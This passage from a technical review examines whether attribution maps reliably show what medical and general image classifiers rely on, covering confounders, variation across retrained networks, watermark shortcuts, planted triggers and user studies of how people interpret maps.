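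A map for a single class can leave out the cause of an error altogether. Suppose that two regions contribute to the scores for "Alzheimer's" and "healthy" as follows:

| Region | Alzheimer's score | Healthy score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Frontal lobe | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | −1 |

A network classifies a patient with Alzheimer's as healthy. Its map for "Alzheimer's" highlights only the hippocampus and looks like the map of a correct diagnosis. The difference between this map and the map for "healthy" shows that the frontal lobe outweighed the hippocampus in the classification.

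The review *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (2020) describes a network that grades brain tumours. For correctly graded scans, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation mostly highlighted the tumour, but also the ventricles around it, which can also be a sign of malignancy. The review attributes some wrong grades to the network's focus on regions outside the tumour.

Before concluding that a network misgrades scans because it relies on regions outside the tumour, researchers need to compare those maps with the maps for correctly graded scans. Suppose the network misgrades 10 of 100 scans, and the map highlights regions outside the tumour in 6 of these 10 and in 18 of the other 90. Such maps are then three times as common among the errors, but 18 of the 24 come from correctly graded scans. To find out whether the region outside the tumour caused a particular error, researchers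 would have to alter that region and see whether the grade changes.

### Why high accuracy is not enough

An accurate network may rely on evidence that its user would reject. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues mention that an attribution method highlighted the spoon in ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce, because spoons often appear in such pictures. If a spoon appears in 80 per cent of the sauce pictures and in 20 per cent of an equal number of other pictures, a classifier that detects only spoons is right 80 per cent of the time. It beats chance because spoons are associated with the label, even though they aren't part of the sauce.

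A test set from the same source can't reveal that a classifier relies on a confounder, because the confounder predicts the class there too. The spoon detector's accuracy would fall to 50 per cent on pictures where spoons are equally common in both classes, much as the networks trained on watermarked dogs lost accuracy when the watermark stopped predicting the class. Images from another hospital or scanner are therefore a better test, although two hospitals can share a confounder.

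Overall accuracy can also be the wrong figure for interpreting a map, because what matters is the classifier's accuracy on similar images. A network that is right on 95 per cent of patients in a common group and 45 per cent of those in a rare group has an overall accuracy of 90 per cent if the rare group makes up a tenth of the total. A map for a patient in the rare group therefore comes from a classifier that is wrong on 55 per cent of such patients.

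### Equally accurate models

A network's accuracy doesn't determine which evidence it uses. Two networks with the same accuracy can use different evidence, and can even give different answers. If each classifies 88 per cent of scans correctly but they make their errors on entirely different scans, they disagree on 24 per cent of the scans.

McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding Using Deep Neural Networks*, compared models that infer from brain activity which task a person is doing. The models' maps varied widely in quality even when the models predicted about equally well. Adversarial training greatly improved the deep networks' maps without making their predictions worse.

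McClure and colleagues measured quality partly on artificial images with nine regions of activity and three classes, A, B and C. Each class has one region of its own, each pair of classes shares one, and three regions are active in all classes. Their correct map for A is the activity in A minus the average activity in the three classes:

| Region active in | Value in the correct map for A |
|---|---|
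| A only | 2/3 |
| A and B, or A and C | 1/3 |
| All classes | 0 |
| B only, or C only | −1/3 |
| B and C | −2/3 |

The quality of a map is its correlation with these values. But a model can recognise A without error from A's own region alone. A faithful map of that model is 1 in this region and 0 elsewhere, and its correlation with the correct values over nine regions of equal size is only 0.61. Because this measure compares a map with all the information in the data, a low correlation may mean that the model uses only part of that information. This may account for some of the differences between equally accurate models.

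### Training the same network again

Networks with the same design and training method can produce different maps. In *Testing the robustness of attribution methods for convolutional neural networks*, Eitel and Ritter (2019) trained a network ten times to detect Alzheimer's disease, using the same data and settings but different random starting weights and a different order of scans each time. They averaged each network's maps over the patients it had classified correctly. Some of the guided backpropagation maps highlighted the hippocampus and others didn't, and maps from the other methods varied similarly.

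Eitel and Ritter measured the variation by listing the ten highest-ranked brain regions for each network and calculating how much the lists overlapped. They ranked the regions by total attribution, by attribution per voxel, and by the ratio of attribution in patients to attribution in healthy people. The table gives the average overlap as a percentage.

| Method | Total | Per voxel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
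| Gradient times input | 72.6 | 69.0 | 46.4 |
| Guided backpropagation | 96.6 | 80.6 | 68.6 |
| LRP | 96.8 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Occlusion | 84.6 | 74.2 | 67.8 |

They treat the overlap as a measure of the methods' robustness and recommend methods that give similar maps for all ten networks. The 2020 review goes further and takes LRP's results as a sign that its type of method is superior.

The overlap can't support that conclusion by itself. If a method gave every voxel the same score, ranking regions by total attribution would rank them by size, and the overlap would be perfect whatever the networks had learned. Guided backpropagation did nearly as well as LRP on this measure, and its maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights. The LRP figure may also depend on which LRP rule was used. With the ε-rule, LRP gives the same maps as gradient times input in many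 ReLU networks, and Eitel and Ritter cite a study of multiple sclerosis in which the two methods agreed almost completely. Yet gradient times input has the lowest overlap in every column of the table.

They also measured the distance between the average maps, which was about ten times as large for occlusion as for the other methods. They scaled each map by its maximum first, so this distance depends on how much of the map is bright. If two maps each have a single bright voxel, in different places, the distance between them is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4. If two maps differ only in that 100 voxels are 0.8 in one and 0.6 in the other, the distance is 2, although both maps mark the same area.

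The ten networks also differed in accuracy, which ranged from 83.1 to 90.1 per cent when averaged over the two classes. Eitel and Ritter think the maps probably vary because each training run ended in a different solution. If so, a method that hides this variation hides a real difference between the networks.

### Separating the network's share from the method's

Thibeau-Sutre, Colliot and colleagues (2019), in *Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks*, came to the opposite conclusion from a similar observation. They too trained networks to detect Alzheimer's disease, on images that give the probability of grey matter at each voxel. The disease reduces grey matter, so their method looks for the smallest smooth area where restoring it would make the network call a patient healthy. If $X(u)$ is the probability of grey matter at voxel $u$, the altered image is

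$$X'(u) = m(u)\,X(u) + (1 - m(u)),$$

where the mask $m(u)$ is 1 where the image stays as it is and 0 where the voxel becomes pure grey matter. The scans are aligned with one another, so a single mask can serve a whole group of patients.

They compared masks in two ways. The first measures how similarly the masks are spread over 120 brain regions, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for the same distribution. The second applies a mask made for one case to another case and records the probability of Alzheimer's disease that the network still gives. A low probability means the mask also works for the other case.

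| Masks compared | Similarity across regions | Remaining probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, same patient, different scans | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| Same network, different patients | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Same training data, network trained again | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Networks trained on different parts of the data | 0.65 | 0.78 |

Masks differed more between retrained networks than between patients within one network. Replacing one research project's patients with another's had little effect on a network's group mask, with similarities between 0.89 and 0.99, and neither did small changes to the method's settings. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues therefore conclude that the method is fairly stable but the training is not.

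The figure of 0.82 is their strongest evidence, because it comes from running the networks. A mask that stopped one network from detecting the disease mostly failed to do the same to another network with the same design and training data, so the two must have responded to different details of the scans. This doesn't quite prove that they relied on different regions, since an optimised mask may exploit quirks of the network it was made for, but requiring the mask to be smooth makes such exploitation less likely.

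The masks for single patients used different settings from the group masks, so the rows of the table aren't strictly comparable. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues report test accuracy of between 86 and 90 per cent for the networks trained on different parts of the data, but they don't report it for the five networks trained on the same part. The claim that performance stayed the same while the masks changed is therefore better documented for the networks trained on different parts.

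The five networks trained on different parts had some strongly masked regions in common. Each network's top five included at least one hippocampus and one parahippocampal gyrus, the area next to it. The fusiform gyrus appeared for four networks and the amygdala for three, while regions such as the putamen appeared only once.

The phrase "at least one hippocampus" suggests a simple reason for some of the variation. The disease usually affects both sides of the brain, so the left and right hippocampus contain much of the same evidence, and a network may rely on either. If one network's mask covers only the left and another's only the right, their similarity is 0. Eitel and Ritter combined the left and right halves of each region before comparing maps, which would make those two maps look identical. The two studies may therefore disagree less about the brain than their figures suggest.

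Their disagreement about the cause is also easier to settle than it seems, because gradient times input, guided backpropagation, LRP and occlusion involve no random numbers. Each method always produces the same map for a given network and scan, so all the variation that Eitel and Ritter found must originate in differences between the networks. The methods differ only in how much of that variation appears in their maps, and some of what appears may have little to do with the evidence a network relies on.

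To find out how much, one can combine several checks:

- Keep the network fixed and vary the method's seed, its settings and the scans. This shows how much the maps change when the network stays the same.
- Compare the predictions of the retrained networks on each scan. If they often disagree, their maps should differ too.
- Alter the region highlighted for one network and run the other networks on the result. If only the first network's score falls, the networks rely on different evidence.
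- Retrain on images with a single planted clue. All accurate networks must then use that clue, so if their maps highlight different places, the method is the likelier cause.

The retraining results also affect how to interpret differences between patients' maps. Böhle and colleagues show maps for two patients whom their network confidently diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease. In one, the relevance lay mostly in the temporal lobe, and in the other, frontal areas played a large part. They suggest that such "fingerprints" might reveal subtypes or stages of the disease. But if a retrained network gives the same patient a different pattern, the pattern depends at least partly on the network. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues warn that it may not be possible to study individual variation with these methods, at least with training sets of this size. A researcher who wants to propose a subtype should first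 check that several retrained networks divide the patients in the same way.

### Averaging maps over retrained networks

Eitel and Ritter recommend reporting averages over repeated training runs, which they call effective but rarely used. If the maps from separate runs vary independently around a common pattern, averaging ten of them reduces the random variation by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.2.

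For signed gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values, the average map has an exact meaning. These methods are linear in the model, so for $K$ networks $f_1, \dots, f_K$

$$A\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k f_k,\ x\Big) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k A(f_k, x).$$

The average of several networks' gradient maps is the gradient map of their ensemble, a classifier whose score is the average of the networks' scores. This is not true of maps that show absolute values. If a pixel has gradients of 0.6 and −0.6 in two networks, its gradient in the ensemble is 0, but the average of the absolute values is 0.6.

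The average map may not accurately describe any of the individual networks. Suppose six of ten networks use only the left hippocampus and four use only the right. The average gives 0.6 to the left and 0.4 to the right, which suggests that the classifier uses both sides, although none of the ten networks does. A hospital that uses one of these networks needs that network's own map. Alternatively, it could use the ensemble as its classifier, which would take ten times as much computation, and the average map would then describe the classifier it uses.

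Combining networks makes more sense when the question is about the disease rather than any one network. Reporting how many networks highlight each region, as well as the average, helps because a hippocampus highlighted for every network is better evidence than a putamen highlighted for one of five.

Agreement between retrained networks doesn't rule out a confounder. If the training images contain one, all ten networks may learn it, and the average map will show it more clearly than any single map. The choice of patients can have a similar effect. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues note that the project that supplied their training scans excluded several forms of the disease, and that its patients mainly have memory loss. They suspect that this partly explains why their networks concentrated on the hippocampus.

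Training on data from different sources is a better check, but few researchers test the stability of their maps at all. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, a review, found no stability test in 62 of 75 studies. Three studies compared networks of the same design trained on data from different sources, and all three concluded that the maps were stable across a whole population. In one of them, the correlation between the two maps was 0.59. One map therefore accounts for about 35 per cent of the variation in the other, so many regions could be bright in one and dark in the other.

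## Whether maps help people find a model's errors

Böhle and colleagues defend maps on the grounds that they may reveal a weak classifier's reliance on artefacts. This defence doesn't require a map to stay the same when the network is retrained, but it holds only if people who look at maps find such faults and don't see ones that aren't there.

### The watermark on the horses

The best-known success comes from a comparison of two image classifiers by Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019). *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* tested them on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a deep network and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that turns statistics about small local patterns into a class score. They recognised horses about equally well, with an average precision of 81.6 per cent for the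 network and 80.5 per cent for the Fisher vector classifier.

The network's LRP maps highlighted the horse and rider, while those of the Fisher vector classifier mostly highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a photographer's watermark. Researchers had used the collection for years without noticing the watermarks.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. When they removed the watermark from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the watermark onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". These edits, rather than the map, are the evidence that the classifier relied on the watermark. The map was only a guide to where to look. In maps for Clark and colleagues' cat and dog pictures, a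 watermark was almost as bright for networks that had not learned to use it as for networks that had.

This fault was fairly easy to spot, because the watermark was a compact, recognisable object away from the animal. The deep network had a less obvious fault. It accepted only square images, so software had padded other pictures by repeating their edge pixels. Around aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network used to recognise aeroplanes. Lapuschkin and colleagues had looked through maps for all 20 classes without noticing this, although several of them had helped to develop LRP.

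They found it by sorting the maps automatically. Their procedure shrinks each map to a 20-by-20 grid of values, links it to the most similar maps, and divides the linked maps into groups for a person to inspect. For the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps, it produced four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other show-jumping scenery, watermarks in upright pictures, and watermarks in wide ones. For the network's aeroplane maps, it separated out those that highlighted the borders, a clue that experts had missed when they looked at the maps one by one. Changing how the software filled the borders strongly affected the network's output.

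### Cues that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether maps can reveal a misleading cue that the user doesn't already suspect. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, which they added to one class in each training set.

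To check whether a network relied on the cue, they added the cue to images the network had assigned to other classes and measured how often its answer changed to the cue's class. They counted a network as reliant if this happened in more than 85 per cent of cases, and as normal if it happened in less than 10 per cent of cases for every cue.

They then compared maps by their structural similarity (SSIM) in several ways. The table gives the results for the tag on hand X-rays.

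| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant network, image with tag, against an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network, image with tag, against the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Reliant against normal network, image without tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

Someone who suspected the tag could have seen it in the reliant network's maps (first row), but could also easily have wrongly concluded that a normal network relied on it (second row). For the dog photographs, the plain gradient's maps matched the tag slightly better for normal networks (0.76) than for reliant ones (0.71).

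The blurred background was harder to detect, even for someone who knew about it. On hand X-rays, maps from the networks that relied on the blur had a similarity of only 0.13 to 0.21 with the ideal map.

The last row of the table represents a user who doesn't know about the tag and has only images without it. A high value means the reliant network's maps look normal, as they did with guided backpropagation. The other three values are low, but a user still might not notice a problem. A user with one network has no normal map for comparison, and even two sound networks can have different maps, as Eitel and Ritter's retrained networks suggest. An image without the tag also has no tag for a map to highlight. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods could reliably reveal an unknown cue.

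*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective at revealing unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing explanations of any type by how well they do this. But even if an explanation contains enough information to reveal a cue, a person still has to notice it.

### Locating a planted trigger

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, made the task easier by assuming that the user already has images that show the fault. They pasted small pictures, called triggers, into the training photographs, about 1 in 3,000 for each trigger, and changed the labels of those photographs. A smiley then made the network classify nearly any photograph as a bullfrog, and a green star made it classify a wallet as an orangutan. The four triggers of this kind caused the intended error on 92 to 98 per cent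 of new images.

In one study, researchers computed maps by 16 methods for 100 photographs with a trigger, and correlated each map with a mask that marked the trigger's position. Only occlusion consistently did better than an edge detector. The plain gradient, LIME and three other methods that alter the input did modestly better than the edge detector on average, and the remaining ten did not.

The correlation is a strict measure because it is highest for maps that fill the whole trigger evenly. The trigger covered 64 by 64 pixels of a 224-by-224 image. A map that marked a quarter of the trigger evenly, and nothing else, would have a correlation of only 0.48, although a person would find the trigger at once. The measure probably favours occlusion, whose patches produce broad marks. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion works less well for very small features, very large ones and combinations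 of several. They also note that networks learn planted triggers unusually strongly, so real faults may be harder to find.

Attribution maps can't show a trigger that appears in none of the user's images. Casper and colleagues therefore also tested nine tools that search for image features that make a classifier give a chosen answer. Most generate the features, and one selects them from natural photographs. A thousand people looked at the results and tried to pick the right trigger from eight options. With any single tool, they were right no more than half of the time on average, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. They also had a list of possible triggers, which someone investigating a real network wouldn't have.

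### What people conclude from a map

Adebayo and colleagues also showed explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only one of the two groups about possible misleading cues. The table gives the median ratings.

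| Shown with the predictions | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Reliant network, no warning | Reliant network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images, such as a hospital tag. Only people who had both the TCAV scores and the warning tended to reject the network that relied on such a concept.

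The maps had some effect. When participants weren't warned, SmoothGrad maps lowered the reliant network's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the normal network's at 4. But at least half of the participants still rated the reliant network 3 or higher, so they didn't reject a classifier that a small tag could fool.

Maps did worse in an earlier experiment. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018), which introduced TCAV, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues trained networks on pictures with written captions and varied how reliable the captions were. They showed maps to 50 people and asked how much the picture and the caption had each mattered to the network. The participants identified the more important one 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

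People may struggle to find a model's errors partly because they have to add up a map's brightness by eye. Suppose a caption covers 5 per cent of the pixels with an average score of 10, and the rest of the picture has an average score of 1. For every 100 pixels, the caption has 50 units of attribution and the rest has 95, so the rest of the picture contributed nearly twice as much even though the caption is ten times as bright.

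### When maps improve decisions

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) is the most detailed overview of such experiments. It reviews 68 user studies found up to February 2024, 47 of which compared people who had maps with people who had none. Maps improved performance in at least one condition in 55 per cent of these 47, made no difference in 70 per cent and made it worse in 30 per cent. The figures add up to more than 100 because one study can have several results. Müller warns that the percentages don't show how large the effects were, and only about half of the 68 studies included a statistical analysis.

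Whether maps helped depended mainly on the task. They helped most often when the task was about the classifier, such as predicting its answer or detecting a bias, but even then only with certain faults. In one series of experiments where people always had to predict a classifier's answers, maps helped when the classifier had a bias and when it correctly separated two similar kinds of leaves. They didn't help when the classifier kept confusing two similar species of fox, presumably because a map that highlights the fox looks much the same for either answer.

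In another study, Grad-CAM maps helped people tell whether a classifier relied on an artefact, but people using integrated gradients did no better than chance. The maps also helped more when the classifier relied on an artefact than when it didn't, which fits the false alarms in the tests with hospital tags.

Developers who use maps professionally told interviewers that maps help them form and test hypotheses about a classifier's faults. But some stopped searching after finding one apparent problem in a few examples, without knowing whether it affected the whole dataset.

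Maps rarely helped when people had to classify the images themselves, whether the images showed everyday objects or required expert knowledge. Experts looking for mines in sonar images were no more accurate with maps than without them. One exception was teaching, where beginners who saw maps as feedback while learning to tell similar classes apart did better on a later test.

The effect also depended on whether the classifier was right. In tasks about the classifier, maps were mostly more helpful when it was wrong. In tasks about the image, maps helped only when the classifier was right, and they could lead people to repeat its mistake when it was wrong. Müller explains that people tend to assume a classifier is correct when its map highlights an informative area. A doctor using a map to decide on a diagnosis therefore can't expect the same benefit as a developer using one to look for a bias.

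### Map quality, format and clinicians

Müller found little evidence that better maps lead to better decisions. People who estimated ages from photographs of faces were equally accurate with normal and distorted maps. They already knew where to look but had difficulty turning wrinkles into a number. In another study, well-placed maps made people more likely to accept the classifier's answer, whether or not it was right. Maps' scores on automated tests, such as those that remove pixels, usually didn't match how much the maps helped people.

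The format of the maps had small effects. Radiologists diagnosed bone fractures more accurately with detailed maps than with coarse ones, and more accurately with ordinary heatmap colours than with red and blue for the presence or absence of a fracture. But the extra detail helped only the more experienced radiologists, and the heatmap colours helped only the less experienced. Another study found no difference between heatmaps and maps that blur the unimportant areas. Adding information about what the classifier had detected, such as similar example images, made a clearer difference. Maps with such information did better than ordinary maps in every study that Müller found on the subject.

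Maps can also make doctors less accurate. In a 2019 study by Sayres and colleagues, which Müller summarises, maps improved physicians' diagnoses when a disease was present but led them to diagnose it in normal images. The harm depends on how common the disease is. Suppose maps raise the share of sick people whom doctors correctly diagnose from 80 to 90 per cent, but also raise the share of healthy people they wrongly diagnose from 5 to 10 per cent. Among 1,000 people, of whom 100 are sick, doctors would correctly diagnose 10 more sick people and wrongly diagnose 45 more healthy people.

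### Looking for confirmation from a second method

Someone who finds a suspicious bright spot might compute a second map with another method to see whether the two maps agree. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, measured how often methods agree on electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity as curves. They trained ten networks for each of nine diagnoses on about 870,000 recordings and compared 12 attribution methods. All the networks were accurate, with areas under the ROC curve above 0.95.

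Closely related methods gave similar maps. Gradient SHAP and a smoothed version of integrated gradients had a correlation of 0.96, but the two calculations are so alike that their agreement is hardly independent confirmation. Correlations between different families of methods were low, so comparing a map with one from a second method often won't show whether a bright spot matters. The low correlations don't prove that any of the maps were wrong, since sensitivities and contributions should differ.

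The maps also changed when Arends and colleagues retrained a network from different starting weights. The average correlation between maps was 0.41 to 0.65 for most methods, 0.29 for guided Grad-CAM and 0.82 for SmoothGrad. When they randomised all the weights of a network that detects an irregular heartbeat, SmoothGrad's maps still correlated somewhat with the original ones, as did those of the plain gradient and guided backpropagation. Some of the agreement between retrained networks' maps, including SmoothGrad's, therefore probably comes from the recording itself rather than from what the networks learned. Arends and colleagues advise doctors and researchers to use maps cautiously and to test them on the task at hand.

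### Discovering a fault and checking a suspicion

These results are easier to reconcile if searching for an unknown fault is treated separately from checking a particular suspicion. Someone searching must first see an image that contains the cue behind the fault. If a fifth of horse pictures have a watermark, a person who looks at maps of ten random horse pictures has an 89 per cent chance of seeing at least one watermark. If a cue appears in 1 of 3,000 images, looking at 100 maps gives only about a 3 per cent chance of seeing it. The person must then recognise the highlighted area as a problem, which is easy for a watermark and hard for a blurred background or a blue border.

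Sorting maps automatically lets people search a whole dataset, but the sorting depends on where the bright areas are in each map. It put the maps of watermarked horse pictures into separate groups for upright and wide pictures, which suggests that it would spread maps across many groups if a mark appeared in a random place in each picture. Finding nothing suspicious in a set of maps is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is sound.

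Checking whether a model relies on a suspected cue is easier than finding an unknown one. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing maps for images that contain the cue, and for the class that the cue would favour. If the maps don't highlight the cue, that is some evidence that the model doesn't rely on it, though weaker evidence for a cue like blur. If they do highlight it, the next step is to edit the image to test whether the cue affects the model's output, because maps can also highlight a cue for normal networks that don't rely on it.

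Someone who already suspects that a network relies on a cue can test this by editing images, without a map. The researchers who planted the hospital tag found out which networks relied on it by adding it to images and counting the changed answers. A map is most useful when it suggests a cue that nobody had thought of testing.

Testing whether a classifier relies on a tag by adding it to X-rays requires a comparison, because any strange object can change the classifier's answer. Suppose that adding the tag changes the answer to the suspected class for 60 of 100 X-rays, and adding a plain grey rectangle of the same size in the same place does so for 8. The difference of 52 is much better evidence that the classifier relies on the tag than the 60 alone. Removing the tag from images that already have it also shows how often the tag decides the answer in practice.

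Some suspected cues, such as a scanner's noise or signs of a patient's age, are hard to add or remove without changing the rest of the image. Researchers can instead test the classifier on images where the cue is unrelated to the class, such as scans of sick and healthy people from the same machine.
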